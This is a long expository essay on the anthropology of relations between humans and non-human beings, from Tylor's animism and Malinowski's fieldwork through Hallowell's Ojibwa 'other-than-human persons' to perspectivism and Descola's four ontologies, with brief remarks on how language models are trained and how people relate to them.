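# How anthropology studies relations between humans and non-human intelligences

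## What ethnography is and why it came to include non-humans

Anthropology is the study of human beings and their societies. Its social and cultural branch relies mainly on ethnography, which means both research through long, first-hand involvement in other people's lives and the written account of that research. Ethnographers set out to study people, but the people they lived among also dealt with non-humans. They put out food for dead relatives, apologised to bears they had killed, and asked ancestors to help the crops grow. Ethnographers could not describe these lives properly without including such dealings, so they wrote about spirits, animals and objects as well as people. More recently, anthropologists have begun to study artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, including computer systems that answer in ordinary language.

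### Tylor's theory of the soul

The English scholar Edward B. Tylor made relations between humans and non-humans a scientific subject in 1871 with his book *Primitive Culture*. He called the belief in spiritual beings animism, and proposed it as the minimum definition of religion. He worked mostly from the reports of missionaries, travellers and officials, which he read with some suspicion. One of his sources claimed that Aboriginal Australians had no religion, but Tylor pointed out that the same book described them leaving a little honey for a spirit whenever they robbed a wild bees' nest.

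Tylor's theory starts from two puzzles that he supposed early thinkers to have faced: what makes a living body different from a dead one, and what the human figures seen in dreams are. The first suggests that each person has a life, which can go away and leave the body insensible. The second suggests that each person has a phantom, which looks like them and can appear far away. Since both belong to the same body and can leave it, early thinkers combined them into a ghost-soul, a thin, vapour-like image that carries life and thought and continues to exist after death. By the same reasoning, animals must have souls too, since they also live and die, seem to want things, and appear in dreams. Plants also sicken and die, and the Dayaks of Borneo held feasts to keep the soul of the rice from departing. Some peoples attributed souls even to boats, weapons and stones. Tylor considered all this an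 early science that later science had overtaken, but still the work of "a fairly consistent and rational primitive philosophy".

The theory was part of a larger theory of progress. Tylor treated grades of culture as stages of development, with animism present at the lowest stage and persisting, much altered, into the highest. He thought old practices could continue after the reasons for them were gone. At Trier in 1781, for example, mourners killed a cavalry general's horse and threw it into his grave, while in Tylor's own day the saddled horse only walked in the funeral procession. Because he saw cultures as stages, Tylor used living people in Australia or Borneo as evidence about Europe's remote past, and he compared their outlook to that of a child who thinks chairs and toys have personalities.

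Tylor's two claims are open to different objections. His account of dreams and death is a reconstruction. He worked backwards from the finished belief to the steps that might have produced it, and had no record of anyone taking them. His ranking of peoples depended on the theory of progress. Everyone alive in 1871 had an equally long history behind them, so the reports alone could not show that one group was at an earlier stage than another.

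### Living in the village

Belief in such a ladder waned in the early twentieth century. *Animism* (Swancutt 2019) connects the decline with anthropologists starting to do their own fieldwork, but adds that the idea never entirely disappeared from the discipline or from popular thinking. The best-known of these fieldworkers is Bronisław Malinowski, who made three expeditions to New Guinea between 1914 and 1918 and spent much of the time in the Trobriand Islands, off its eastern end. Revisionists have criticized his book on the islanders' ceremonial exchange of shell valuables, but *Argonauts Revisited* (Hann and James) notes that it is still widely regarded as the foundation of modern ethnographic method.

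The method is now called participant observation. Malinowski (1922), in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific*, began by advising researchers to live in the village, away from other Europeans, so that they are present for quarrels, illnesses and rites, and the villagers stop altering their behaviour for a visitor. He learned the language and eventually took his notes in it. He joined in games and visits, and people were quick to point out his breaches of etiquette. He also depended on the words and explanations of local people, known as informants, but he learned to be careful about what he asked them. Questions such as "How do you punish a criminal?" produced no useful answers. When a real crime occurred, people argued and took sides, and from enough such cases he could work out the rules. He also wanted to record what he called the "imponderabilia of actual life", such as the tone of talk around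 the fire, or whether people performed a ceremony in earnest or half as a joke. His aim was "to grasp the native's point of view".

Malinowski's findings did not fit well with the idea that humanity climbs a ladder of progress. Trobriand gardeners used spells and rites to make their yams grow. They also knew that the crop depended on clearing the scrub and manuring the ground with ash, and Malinowski reported that neither kind of knowledge obscured the other. The same gardener, on the same morning, was doing things that theorists of progress assigned to different ages of humanity. This removed the reason for treating living islanders as relics, though it didn't disprove Tylor's guess about dreams in prehistory, which fieldwork could not test. Malinowski was slow to draw the whole conclusion. He went on writing of "savages" and of higher and lower stages, and he credited Tylor with replacing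 cruder notions such as "devil-worship".

### What people say and what they do

Malinowski faced a hard problem of method when he studied Trobriand beliefs about spirits. Trobrianders held that their dead, the *baloma*, live on the island of Tuma and return to visit the villages at the harvest festival. In *Magic Science and Religion and Other Essays*, a posthumous collection that includes his 1916 essay on these spirits, Malinowski (1948) recalled asking one informant after another how they imagined the return. Their answers were fragmentary and contradicted each other. He could have worked out an average opinion, but that seemed arbitrary to him and would have ignored most of the evidence. People still knew how to behave towards the spirits even when they could not say what they thought about them. They built platforms, displayed valuables and food, and drove the spirits out at the end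 of the festival.

Malinowski made it a first principle to distinguish between a person's private opinion, informants' answers to questions, and public ceremony. He also found evidence of emotional attitudes in people's conduct. In Mailu, on the south coast of New Guinea, nobody would walk alone at night beyond earshot of the village for any amount of tobacco, whereas Trobrianders behaved quite differently. But conduct alone was not enough to establish a belief. Trobrianders always gave up mourning immediately after the spirits had been driven out, as if they had been waiting for the dead person to leave. The islanders did not endorse that interpretation, so Malinowski refused to count it among their beliefs.

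Malinowski did not always keep to his own rule. He reported that all Trobrianders believed the dead eventually return to life as babies, and for a century most specialists repeated it. In 2020 Jarillo, Darrah and colleagues, several of them Trobrianders, published a restudy, *Where are our ancestors?*, based on private interviews with 92 islanders in the local language. Sixty-two percent rejected rebirth outright, and most of the others allowed it only for those who had died as infants, so 90 percent denied it for adults. Beliefs can change in a hundred years, and other observers after Malinowski had also reported rebirth. But the restudy also cites a letter from September 1918, in which a trader who had helped Malinowski with his research told him that villagers now denied the doctrine. When asked why they had told Malinowski otherwise, the villagers replied that he had told them, and "we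 were afraid to contradict him".

That letter makes it hard to attribute the whole discrepancy to change. Part of the old account survived, since all but one of the 92 agreed that the dead attend important activities of the living, as the platforms and the food had suggested. The doubtful part rested on pressing informants for a doctrine, and Malinowski himself later conceded that rebirth had little influence on custom.

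### Winks and twitches

Watching what people do doesn't always show what they mean by it. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they share, without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy makes fun of the wink by imitating it badly, and later practises the imitation at home in front of a mirror. The eyelid moves in much the same way in all four cases.

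A thin description of a wink records only the movement of the eyelid. A thick description also explains what the movement counts as, for whom, and under which shared understandings. Geertz held that ethnography consists of thick description. He gives an example from his field notes, in which robbers in Morocco in 1912 attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. A local trade pact entitled Cohen to claim several times the value of his losses, so he went with an allied sheikh and some armed men and seized the flocks of the robbers' tribe. The tribe rode out to fight, saw who had come, and after long talks agreed to pay five hundred sheep. The French, who had officially abolished the pact, then accused Cohen of spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. A thin description of the seizure would record only that some men drove off some animals. Whether it was theft,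 the collection of a debt or treason depended on whose understanding one followed. Geertz heard the story in 1968 from an informant, who was himself interpreting it, and concluded that anthropologists' data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions".

Geertz denied that this makes every interpretation as good as any other. He thought coherence was a poor guide to which are better, since nothing is so coherent as a paranoid's delusion. His test was whether an account distinguishes winks from twitches. An ethnographer can apply it to boys by questioning them, watching them again, and talking to their friends, and nobody doubts that boys can wink. But a hunter may hear a branch crack and take it as a warning from the forest. In a thick description, the ethnographer can explain what the warning means to him, who taught him to listen for it, and what he does next, but can't establish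 whether the forest meant to warn him.

### Agent, person, mind

Discussion of the forest, or of a chatbot, quickly becomes confused unless it distinguishes between agents, persons and minds. An agent is anything that people treat as a source of action, whether or not it has a mind. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns 2026), a survey of anthropological work on the subject, describes agency as the capacity to change the world around us, which also requires no thoughts or feelings. A person is a being that people treat as able to understand, respond and bear obligations. Persons in this sense need not be human, a usage that owes much to A. Irving Hallowell, who recast animism as relating to some non-humans as persons. A mind is a capacity to perceive, feel, want or think, and whether a being has one does not depend on how people treat it.

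When a company discharges waste into a river and a dog falls ill from drinking the water, all three can count as agents. The company releases the waste, the river carries it downstream, and the dog learns to avoid the water and drags its owner away from the bank. Only the dog plainly has a mind. The company's employees have minds, but whether the company has one of its own is at best a philosophical question, and a court can hold the company liable without answering it. The court treats the company as a person because it can sign contracts, answer a complaint and owe damages. The court does not treat the dog as a person, though its owner may do so at home, scolding it as if it should have known better.

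People disagree most about the river, which a hydrologist sees as moving water. Swancutt relates that an elderly hunter of the Yukaghir, a people of Siberia, told the anthropologist Rane Willerslev that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. He said that stones, skis and food are also alive, but that they cannot move and do not count as people.

This could be called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human. Tylor quoted the philosopher David Hume on a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". Such a tendency does not easily explain the hunter's stones, since it should have applied to them too. People also often use the word to accuse someone of a mistake, which is not part of its definition. Someone who says that a sick dog is miserable attributes to it a trait that humans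 have, and is probably right. To call an attribution a mistake, one needs to know something about the being as well as about the person speaking.

### Language models and the two questions

The newest of these non-humans is the language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to continue it. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives it a stretch of text, and the function assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The program then checks which piece actually came next, adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting system can continue almost any text, such as a recipe or a quarrel, in a voice that fits. Developers usually then train it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and tasks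 with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, until it reliably replies like a helpful assistant. It produces each reply piece by piece, as a continuation of the conversation so far, which often includes developer instructions that the user does not see. Many current systems can also search the web, run programs and work through long tasks on their own.

People already thank these systems, confide in them and argue with them, and an ethnographer can study that much as Malinowski studied the platforms and the food. Such a study describes how people relate to a being, including what they say to it, what they expect from it and what they think they owe it. What the being is like, and in particular whether it perceives, wants or feels anything, is a separate question. Anyone who uses the relationship as evidence on that question has to argue that it counts, since people may show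 elaborate courtesy to something that has no mind or treat something that has one as equipment.

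## Animism: treating some non-humans as persons

Anthropologists' current idea of animism comes largely from A. Irving Hallowell, an American who spent parts of seven summers between 1930 and 1940 among the Ojibwa of the Berens River, in central Canada. About 900 people lived along the river, and they supported themselves mainly by hunting and fishing. A local chief, William Berens, guided Hallowell and translated for him. According to *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism* (Żerkowski, 2020), Berens even told him sacred stories in summer, when Ojibwa custom forbade it.

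When Hallowell wrote *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), social scientists took "person" to mean a human being. He argued that this left out much of Ojibwa social life. The Ojibwa used the word "grandfather" for old men, related to them or not, and also for the sun, for the Thunder Birds whose voices are the thunder, and for the beings who visited them in dreams. Both kinds of grandfather gave blessings. An old man who named a child passed on a blessing he had received from a dream visitor. Hallowell wanted to describe human and non-human grandfathers together, rather than leave the old men to students of kinship and the dream visitors to students of religion, so he called the non-human ones "other-than-human persons".

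These persons did not need a human shape. Thunder Birds could look like hawks or like women, and the remote High God had no described form. The Ojibwa knew persons by how they acted. Persons understood speech, remembered, made choices, and could surprise you. One of Hallowell's informants recalled sitting in a tent during a storm with an old couple. After a clap of thunder, the man asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she said she hadn't caught it. The exchange impressed Hallowell because it was casual, not part of a rite or an explanation of doctrine to a visitor.

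A hunter named Birchstick told him about a more dangerous conversation, with a bear he had shot at and missed. The bear reared up, and Birchstick held it off with the butt of his gun. His father used to say that a bear always understands what you tell it, so Birchstick told this one to go away if it wanted to live. It let go of the gun and walked off, and he left it alone. The story suggests that Birchstick tried to reach an agreement with the bear in an emergency. It is weak evidence that bears understand Ojibwa, because the bear may simply have lost interest in a man who stood his ground.

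Dealings with persons also created obligations. A boy who fasted to obtain a dream visitor's help had to keep the dream largely secret, and might have to observe other prohibitions. Hunters had to treat dead animals properly, for instance by throwing the bones into water, or the "master" of the species would withhold game. In one story, a boy was dissatisfied with his first blessing and demanded to dream of every leaf on every tree, so that nothing would be hidden from him. The visitor agreed, but told him he would fall ill when the leaves began to drop and die when the last one fell. The Ojibwa condemned hoarding among humans as the same kind of greed.

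### "No! But some are"

Ojibwa nouns belong to two classes, which Europeans named animate and inanimate. The animate class includes people and animals, but also stones, kettles, pipes and some trees. Hallowell was careful not to infer from this that the Ojibwa think kettles are alive. Grammatical classes often look arbitrary, as when French makes a table feminine, and no Ojibwa speaker could state the principle behind these two. The grammar gave him a reason to ask what people thought of stones, but he couldn't learn the answer from the grammar alone.

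He therefore asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man, whom Żerkowski identifies as Alec Keeper, thought for a long while and replied, "No! But some are." Malinowski had found that such general questions tend to produce worthless answers, and some Trobrianders were afraid to contradict him. But Keeper did not give the "yes" that the question invited, which makes his reply more credible than agreement would have been.

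It contradicts the anthropologist Diamond Jenness's claim that to the Ojibwa "all objects have life". Hallowell added that if Jenness were right, the existence of a class of inanimate nouns would be puzzling. This second argument is weaker, because Hallowell had just warned against inferring beliefs from grammar, and that warning applies to inanimate nouns as much as to animate ones such as the word for kettle.

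Accounts of particular stones are better evidence. Keeper said that he had seen a big round stone roll along behind his father during the Midewiwin, a ceremony of the Ojibwa medicine society. People credited this to his father's power, not to a decision by the stone. Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. When his great-grandfather tapped it with a new knife, it would open its mouth and he would take out a small bag of medicine. The boulder no longer did this by Berens's time. A white trader dug up a similar boulder in his potato patch. He thought it must belong to the lodge of John Duck, a ceremonial leader, and sent for him. Duck bent down, quietly asked the boulder whether it had ever been in his lodge, and reported that it said no.

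Hallowell's notes on the other stones did not record whether anyone spoke to them, though he allowed that people may well have done so. He did not infer from Duck's example that the Ojibwa regard boulders in general as persons. He thought that they expected most stones to lie still, as he did, but that unlike him they did not rule out in advance that one might move. "The crucial test is experience", he wrote. People applied such a test when a boy of about twelve said that he had found a Thunder Bird lying on the rocks in a storm. His elders doubted him at first, but accepted his account after a man who had dreamed of a Thunder Bird confirmed the description. An outsider may not count a dream as confirmation, but the elders plainly did not believe every claim they heard.

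Keeper's answer refutes the claim that all animists think everything is alive. Some do, and Swancutt cites urban shamans in Stockholm who hold that everything is alive and full of "Spirit". An ethnographer has to find out in each place whether people share this view.

### How sharing makes persons

Hallowell described Ojibwa persons but did not explain how people come to see the world that way, or why they continue to. In *"Animism" Revisited*, Bird-David (1999) proposed an answer based on her fieldwork with the Nayaka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of South India. The community had fewer than 70 people in 1978 and 1979. Families ate and slept outdoors beside fires a few metres apart. Custom required them to give whatever anyone asked for, so a man who wanted to keep something hid it to avoid refusing. They knew each other by how they behaved in company. Several men were named Mathen, so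 people called one the Mathen who laughs a lot and another the Mathen who listens attentively. Anyone who kept sharing with them, including Bird-David, became kin.

The Nayaka extended this to some of the hills and animals around them. They called such beings *devaru*, and addressed them as grandmother or grandfather. At periodic gatherings, performers in trance brought the devaru to life, and everyone else joked with them, argued with them, and asked them for help. Bird-David argued that a hill becomes a relative, and therefore a person, through the Nayaka's dealings with it. Tylor had supposed the reverse, that people first conclude that a hill has a soul and then behave accordingly. Bird-David called animism a relational epistemology, meaning a way of knowing something by keeping up a relationship with it and noticing how it changes as you act, much as most people know their neighbours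 without any theory of what a neighbour is.

She thought Tylor misread animists because he assumed they shared a European idea of the self as a spirit inside a body. He had only read about the peoples he called savages, but he had once spent a month in London investigating séances.

Bird-David's account explains well why devaru seem obvious to people who have argued with them since childhood, but it is less clear what those people learn about the hill. A neighbour can correct your impression of her, whereas people get the hill's answers through a performer in trance or from events in the forest that they take as responses. Bird-David did not present her perspective as more valid than others, and her argument leaves open whether the hill takes any part in the relationship.

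The British anthropologist Tim Ingold objects to describing animists as people who add "agency" to objects. Harvey (2017), in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, quotes his view that animism is about "bringing things back to life". To speak of adding agency is to assume that things are inert until something magical is added to them. Ingold assumes a world already in motion, in which things are more than a background for human action. Hallowell had made a similar point: saying that the Ojibwa "personify" the sun implies that they first saw it as a lifeless object, and he found no evidence that they ever had. Ingold's objection is fair, but it does not explain Keeper's answer. If all things are alive in Ingold's sense, Keeper must have meant something else when he singled out some stones as alive.

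Harvey, a scholar of religion, suggests that Keeper was talking about relationships. Perhaps any stone could be animate, but only some stones had active relations with people. Harvey named this general approach the "new animism". In his version, beings become persons by behaving as persons should, above all in how they give and receive. One of his examples is the prayer-stick of the Zuni, in the American Southwest, which receives its life from its maker and from the turkey, eagle and other beings that contribute to it. Another example fits less well, because Zuni *koko* masks are always persons, even when outsiders make them and believe they are only making replicas.

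### Skis, prey and aeroplanes

The Yukaghir of Siberia raise a similar difficulty. Keeper had said that most stones are not alive, whereas an elderly Yukaghir hunter told Rane Willerslev that stones and skis are alive but are not people. Swancutt reports that some Yukaghir explain the difference by counting souls. Skis and stones have only a shadow soul, while people, animals, trees and rivers also have souls that make them move, grow and breathe. Personhood here depends on what a thing can do and what it contains. Closeness alone does not confer it, so skis don't become people even if a hunter depends on them every day of the winter.

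Hunters among the Eveny, also in Siberia, treat animals as persons by deceiving them. They regard the spirits of game animals as parents who may take pity on hungry children and offer themselves as food. An adult hunter's body has "closed" with age, which protects him from attack but makes him less pitiable. He may therefore bring a child as bait. The animal approaches out of pity, and the hunter shoots it. The child then carries the meat home on a guardian reindeer, which wards off the spirit's revenge, while the hunter pleads that the animal came willingly and should not harm them.

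The Eveny hunt is not reciprocal if reciprocity means that each side gives willingly and gets its due. Yet the trick makes sense only if the animal can feel pity, and the precautions only if it can resent being fooled. Reciprocity is a more useful test of personhood if it requires only that the other party can hold you to account. The Ojibwa master who withholds game and the cheated Eveny animal both meet this condition, but a stone that rolls because a powerful man is singing does not.

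People who fear being held to account can try to stay out of relationships with non-human persons. Among the Bidayuh of Malaysian Borneo, some young Christians chose to forget the rules for dealing with spirits, or never learned them properly. The spirits were thought to forgive ignorance more readily than carelessness. The Yup'ik of the Bering Sea coast say that the ocean has eyes and dislikes people who come to the shore soon after a birth or a death. Such people wait until early spring, when bird droppings and seals' blood blind the ocean's eyes and make it safe to return.

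Among the Chewong of the Malaysian rainforest, whether something counted as a person depended even more on the occasion. The anthropologist Signe Howell found that they use one word, *ruwai*, for a shaman's consciousness and for the spirit-guides who help him. A shaman with an established guide can send his consciousness on a journey, during which any being or object may turn out to be conscious. Japanese aeroplanes that flew over the forest in the Second World War later became spirit-guides, and one shaman's song about them is still in use. A shaman's encounter could therefore lead the Chewong to recognise as a person something that nobody had previously thought of as one.

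### Romance and belief

Critics suspect that the new animism makes relations with non-human persons sound too agreeable. Żerkowski calls Harvey's version a moral and ideological project, and notes that Harvey ended a 2005 book by urging readers to respect all the persons in the "community of life". Harvey replies that persons do not have to be good, and that the Ojibwa worked out their customs in tense dealings between species that sometimes compete and sometimes eat each other. The ethnography supports him. Hallowell's friends warned him that a pleasant old man might be a sorcerer. One of them believed that a sorcerer had bewitched him. When a bear kept visiting his camp, he went out at night and shouted threats at it because he thought it was that sorcerer in disguise.

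The same incident supports a more serious objection, that relational accounts leave out belief. Harvey denies that personhood consists in having an inner property, such as a mind or spirit. Hallowell thought that Ojibwa persons had a lasting soul inside a body that could change shape, and Żerkowski complains that later writers have claimed him as a founder while dropping this part. Those writers' best reply is that the Ojibwa had no such formula. Hallowell composed it himself, imagining how an Ojibwa might put the matter, and people threw bones into the water without reciting it. Still, the man's shouting at the bear makes no sense unless he believed that a sorcerer could look like one. Ethnographers can do without a general doctrine of souls more easily than without specific beliefs like this.

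Yukaghir hunters believe in spirits, but not solemnly or constantly. They crow like ravens while they remove a dead bear's eyes, so that its spirit will not blame a human. Willerslev heard one hunter call out to the bear that a man had killed it, and name him. The man with the knife was briefly shocked, then burst out laughing. On another occasion, hunters bowed to a plastic doll and fed it fat and blood as if it were a spirit-master. They told Willerslev that they were just having fun, but also that without laughter there would be no luck, which suggests they still believed to some extent.

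Anthropologists can also influence the beliefs they record. Swancutt and Mazard, in *Anthropological Knowledge Making, the Reflexive Feedback Loop, and Conceptualizations of the Soul*, criticise Harvey and the French anthropologist Philippe Descola for portraying animism as timeless. They describe Monosi Raika, one of the Sora of eastern India, who had come to think that the spirits of the dead only oppressed people. The anthropologist Piers Vitebsky urged him to study Sora texts and kinship. Raika changed his mind, and the two men wrote a handbook of Sora knowledge and distributed it locally. A later ethnographer who interviewed its readers would be recording beliefs that Vitebsky had helped shape.

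The word "person" may be partly an anthropologist's contribution. In the 1960s and 1970s, Mary Black studied how Ojibwa in Minnesota and Ontario classified living things, and found no support for a class matching Hallowell's "persons". The nearest word, *bemaadiziwaad*, means "those who are living", and speakers used it sometimes for humans alone and sometimes for everything alive. Her informants spoke only from their own experience, expected other people's accounts to differ, and were often content to wait before deciding what they had met. One person found a dead pelican, but it wasn't clear that the bird had been a Thunder Bird until a storm followed.

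## Perspectivism and Descola's four ontologies

The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro (1998), in *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism*, asked why animals, if they are persons, do not treat humans as fellow persons. Jaguars attack people, for example, and peccaries, which resemble wild pigs, run away from them. His answer, called perspectivism, draws mostly on other ethnographers' reports on the indigenous peoples of the Americas, above all in Amazonia. In the same decade Philippe Descola, who had worked with the Achuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, began to classify peoples by how they think humans and non-humans differ. In anthropology, an ontology is a people's working account of what kinds of beings exist and how they differ.

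### Blood and manioc beer

Perspectivism starts from the idea that every kind of being sees itself as human. Jaguars at home see each other as people, with chiefs, shamans and ceremonies, and they see their own fur and claws as ornaments or tools. They have the same kind of soul as humans, so they have the same concepts, such as beer, houses, hunting and in-laws.

Their bodies, however, are different. Viveiros de Castro uses "body" to mean mainly a creature's habits and capacities rather than its anatomy. These include what it eats, how it communicates, and whether it lives alone or in company. Because jaguars live differently from humans, what humans see as blood is, to a jaguar, manioc beer, the fermented root drink that Amazonian hosts offer their guests. Vultures see the maggots in rotting meat as grilled fish, and tapirs see a muddy waterhole as a great ceremonial house.

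This also explains why animals do not treat us as people. A jaguar sees itself as a person and eats what people eat, so it sees a human as a peccary. A peccary sees the same human as a predator or a dangerous spirit. Each kind sees only its own members as human. Only shamans can safely take up another kind's point of view and come back to describe it.

These ideas affect how people eat and travel. Myths describe a time when animals were human, and because their souls are still human, their meat may be dangerous. In some societies a shaman must neutralise the animal's spirit or turn the meat into plant food before anyone eats it. Otherwise, the spirit may take revenge by making the eater ill. A man alone in the forest may meet what looks like an animal, which then speaks to him. If he answers, he accepts its view of the meeting, in which it is the human, and he may turn into one of its kind.

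Many Amazonians describe an animal's visible form as clothing. Viveiros de Castro compares this clothing to diving equipment, which a diver wears to breathe underwater. A shaman likewise puts on a jaguar's form to gain the jaguar's powers, not to hide.

Europeans and North Americans usually assume that there is one nature and many cultures. On this assumption, a physicist and an Ojibwa elder who explain thunder differently are still explaining the same thunder. Viveiros de Castro argued that Amazonian peoples instead assume one culture and many natures, a position he called multinaturalism. On his account, tapirs and humans share the same idea of a ceremonial house, but what is mud in the human world is a ceremonial house in the tapir's, and the tapir is not mistaken. He conceded that this reversal was "perhaps too symmetrical to be more than speculative", and anthropologists still disagree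 about whether to take such claims literally.

Viveiros de Castro's favourite illustration is a story that the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss took from a Spanish chronicle. Some years after Columbus reached the Antilles, the Spanish sent commissions to find out whether the islanders had souls. The islanders, meanwhile, were drowning white captives and watching to see whether the corpses rotted. Viveiros de Castro infers that the Spanish doubted the islanders' souls but not their bodies. In his reading, the islanders assumed the strangers had souls, as they believed animals and spirits did, and wanted to know whether their bodies were human or the incorruptible bodies of spirits. The story fits his theory neatly, but we have only the Spanish account of it.

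Fieldwork with particular peoples provides better evidence. *Perspectivism*, a survey for archaeologists, describes what the Swedish ethnographer Kaj Århem learned from the Makuna of Colombia in 1989. The Makuna hold that the water deer drink is beer to them, and that fish take off their skins when they enter their own houses, as people take off their shirts. Tania Stolze Lima, who developed perspectivism in dialogue with Viveiros de Castro, worked with the Yudjá of Brazil. The Yudjá think peccaries hear flute music where humans hear a whistle. Lima found that the Yudjá regard peccaries as animals but say that peccaries consider themselves human.

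### Controlled misunderstanding

In *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation*, Viveiros de Castro (2004) used a type of Amazonian myth to explain how anthropologists should translate. A man lost in the forest comes to a strange village, where the inhabitants invite him to drink manioc beer. He accepts, and they bring him a gourd full of human blood. The guest and his hosts mean the same thing by "beer", the proper drink for people, but they apply the word to different liquids. Viveiros de Castro calls this an equivocation.

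Viveiros de Castro wanted anthropologists to watch for one expression that refers to two things, whereas translators usually look for two expressions that refer to one thing, as "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both refer to Venus. He wanted anthropologists to keep the difference between the two meanings in view rather than hide it. He thought they could never get rid of misunderstandings over such expressions but could control them, in the sense that walking is controlled falling.

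Viveiros de Castro had run into one himself. The Brazilian musician Milton Nascimento spent two weeks with the Cashinahua of the Jordão river, who warmly addressed him and his companions as *txai*. He decided to call his next album *Txai*, and a friend asked Viveiros de Castro to write a sleeve note explaining that the word meant "brother". Viveiros de Castro replied that it could mean almost anything except "brother". A Cashinahua man uses it for his cross-cousins, for men whose sisters he could marry, and for outsiders, including enemies. He would be most reluctant to use it for his own brother. "Brother-in-law" is a closer translation, but the friend thought it would make a ridiculous album title, and someone else wrote the note.

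Nascimento was partly right, because the Cashinahua do use *txai* where a Brazilian would say "brother". But the idea behind the friendliness differs. Brothers are connected by having the same parents, while brothers-in-law are connected by their different relations to a woman, who is sister to one and wife to the other. A Brazilian who calls a stranger "brother" appeals to something they share, whereas a Cashinahua man who calls a stranger *txai* creates a relationship based on their difference.

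An ethnographer can check this account by noting whom Cashinahua men call *txai* and asking the men why. In conversations with jaguars, as with the Nayaka's hills, people supply both sides, so the method can only improve a translation of what people say about jaguars.

### Descola's table

Descola set out his full classification in *Beyond Nature and Culture*, first published in French in 2005. It is based on how people compare themselves with other beings in two respects, interiority and physicality. Harvey quotes Descola's definition of interiority as "self-reflexive inwardness", which covers what others call a mind or soul, and of physicality as the dispositions that make physical action possible. People may see another being as like or unlike themselves in each respect, which produces four combinations.

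| | Similar interiority | Different interiority |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar physicality** | **Totemism:** the Nungar of south-western Australia, who share both temperament and bodily qualities with the crow or the white cockatoo | **Naturalism:** European and North American laboratories that test medicines on mice |
| **Different physicality** | **Animism:** the Makuna, for whom animals have human-like souls inside different bodies | **Analogism:** classical Chinese cosmology, which links the liver with wood, spring and the east |

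The Nungar had two divisions, whose names mean roughly "the watcher" and "the getter" and are also the words for the crow and the white cockatoo, respectively. A person of the first division and a crow belong together because both are watchers, in character and in build. This differs from the everyday sense of a totem as a badge or mascot.

Researchers test a medicine on mice because they expect the animals' bodies to respond much as human bodies do. They do not ask the mice for consent, because they assume that mice lack the kind of mind needed to give it. In analogism, every being differs from every other in both inner life and body, and people order this variety by finding correspondences, such as the one between an organ and a season.

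Descola designed his table to describe how people classify beings, not to measure what those beings can do. If a laboratory mouse escaped into a Makuna house, the people around it would classify it under animism instead of naturalism, though the mouse itself would be the same. Similarly, users who disagree about a chatbot can classify it differently without any difference in the chatbot.

According to Swancutt, Descola treats perspectivism as a variety of animism, whereas Viveiros de Castro calls it a "bomb" under the naturalism from which Descola classifies everyone else. Viveiros de Castro had already objected to earlier versions of the scheme in 1998. He argued that animists could not model nature on their own society, as some commentators say they do, without first separating the two, which is a European habit. He also thought that animism alone could not explain why animals fail to see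 us as people. This second objection is more useful because Descola's table includes the animist view that bodies differ but leaves open what follows from the difference. Perspectivism gives one detailed answer. Other animists may give another answer or none, so the two theories can both be right about the same people.

### Three animisms, or two at once

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *On the ontological scheme of Beyond nature and culture* (2014) that three of the four ontologies are forms of animism. He called animism proper "communal", totemism "segmentary" and analogism "hierarchical", and noted that the same society often has more than one of them. He did not deny that Descola's four patterns exist, but he objected to placing them on the same level, because people treat humanity as the common ground of being in all three forms of animism.

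Descola (2014), in *The grid and the tree*, replied that Sahlins had conflated three levels of analysis: how people identify beings, how they group them, and how they relate to them. This is a fair point about the labels, since "segmentary" and "hierarchical" describe how groups are arranged, while the table describes what each being is like. But the table partly supports Sahlins, because totemism and animism are both in the column for similar interiority and so share something human-like. Analogism is in the other column, and there Sahlins's case depends on whether analogists see something human in all the beings they distinguish.

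A more practical difficulty is that some people combine ontologies. Harvey cites the anthropologist Johannes Neurath, who found that the Huichol of western Mexico are adept at combining animism with analogism. Some Eveny hunters combine animism with totemism in a single hunt, in which a child serves as bait. Swancutt explains that while the child attracts the animal, both have "open" bodies and so share the same substance and the same interior, which is totemism. Once the hunters treat the animal as prey, its body is of a different, edible kind, which is animism. Descola's categories therefore describe how someone treats a particular being at a particular moment better than they describe whole peoples.

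The Chinese case raises a deeper problem for Descola's table. William Matthews, whose work Swancutt summarises, studied Chinese divination, whose practitioners hold that everything consists of one energy-substance, *qi*, so humans and non-humans are alike both inside and out. He concluded that the divination doesn't rest on analogies between different things. Matthews calls this view homologism and would put it in the place Descola gave to totemism. That would move one of Descola's examples of analogism to the opposite corner of the table. The disagreement may be partly about Chinese thought, but it also arises because *qi* is neither interiority nor physicality, and anyone who uses the table has to force it into both.

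### How uniform is Amazonia?

The best-known critics of perspectivism are specialists on the same region. Terence Turner, who worked with the Kayapo of Brazil, published his criticism in 2009. His book *The Fire of the Jaguar* (2017) reprints it, and a Portuguese version, *A crise do estruturalismo tardio* (Turner and Santos 2026), appeared in a Brazilian journal. The Kayapo myth that gives the book its title only partly fits Viveiros de Castro's view that in indigenous American myths animals lose human qualities while humans stay as they always were. At the start of this myth, humans have no fire, so they warm bits of meat in the sun. They later take fire from the jaguar, who is left to eat its meat raw. The jaguar loses a human quality, as the theory predicts, but the humans gain one they had never had.

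In *The Politics of Perspectivism* (2012), the Brazilian anthropologist Ramos endorses Turner's point that one people's jaguars need not see what another people's jaguars see. The jaguar in Viveiros de Castro's 1998 article belongs to no particular people, and drinks manioc beer in one passage and maize beer in another. The slip is trivial, but it shows that he assembled the example from several places. Ramos complains that perspectivists habitually combine suitable fragments from different ethnographies. She argues that this makes peoples with different languages and histories look much the same, and that the apparent agreement encourages more research of the same kind.

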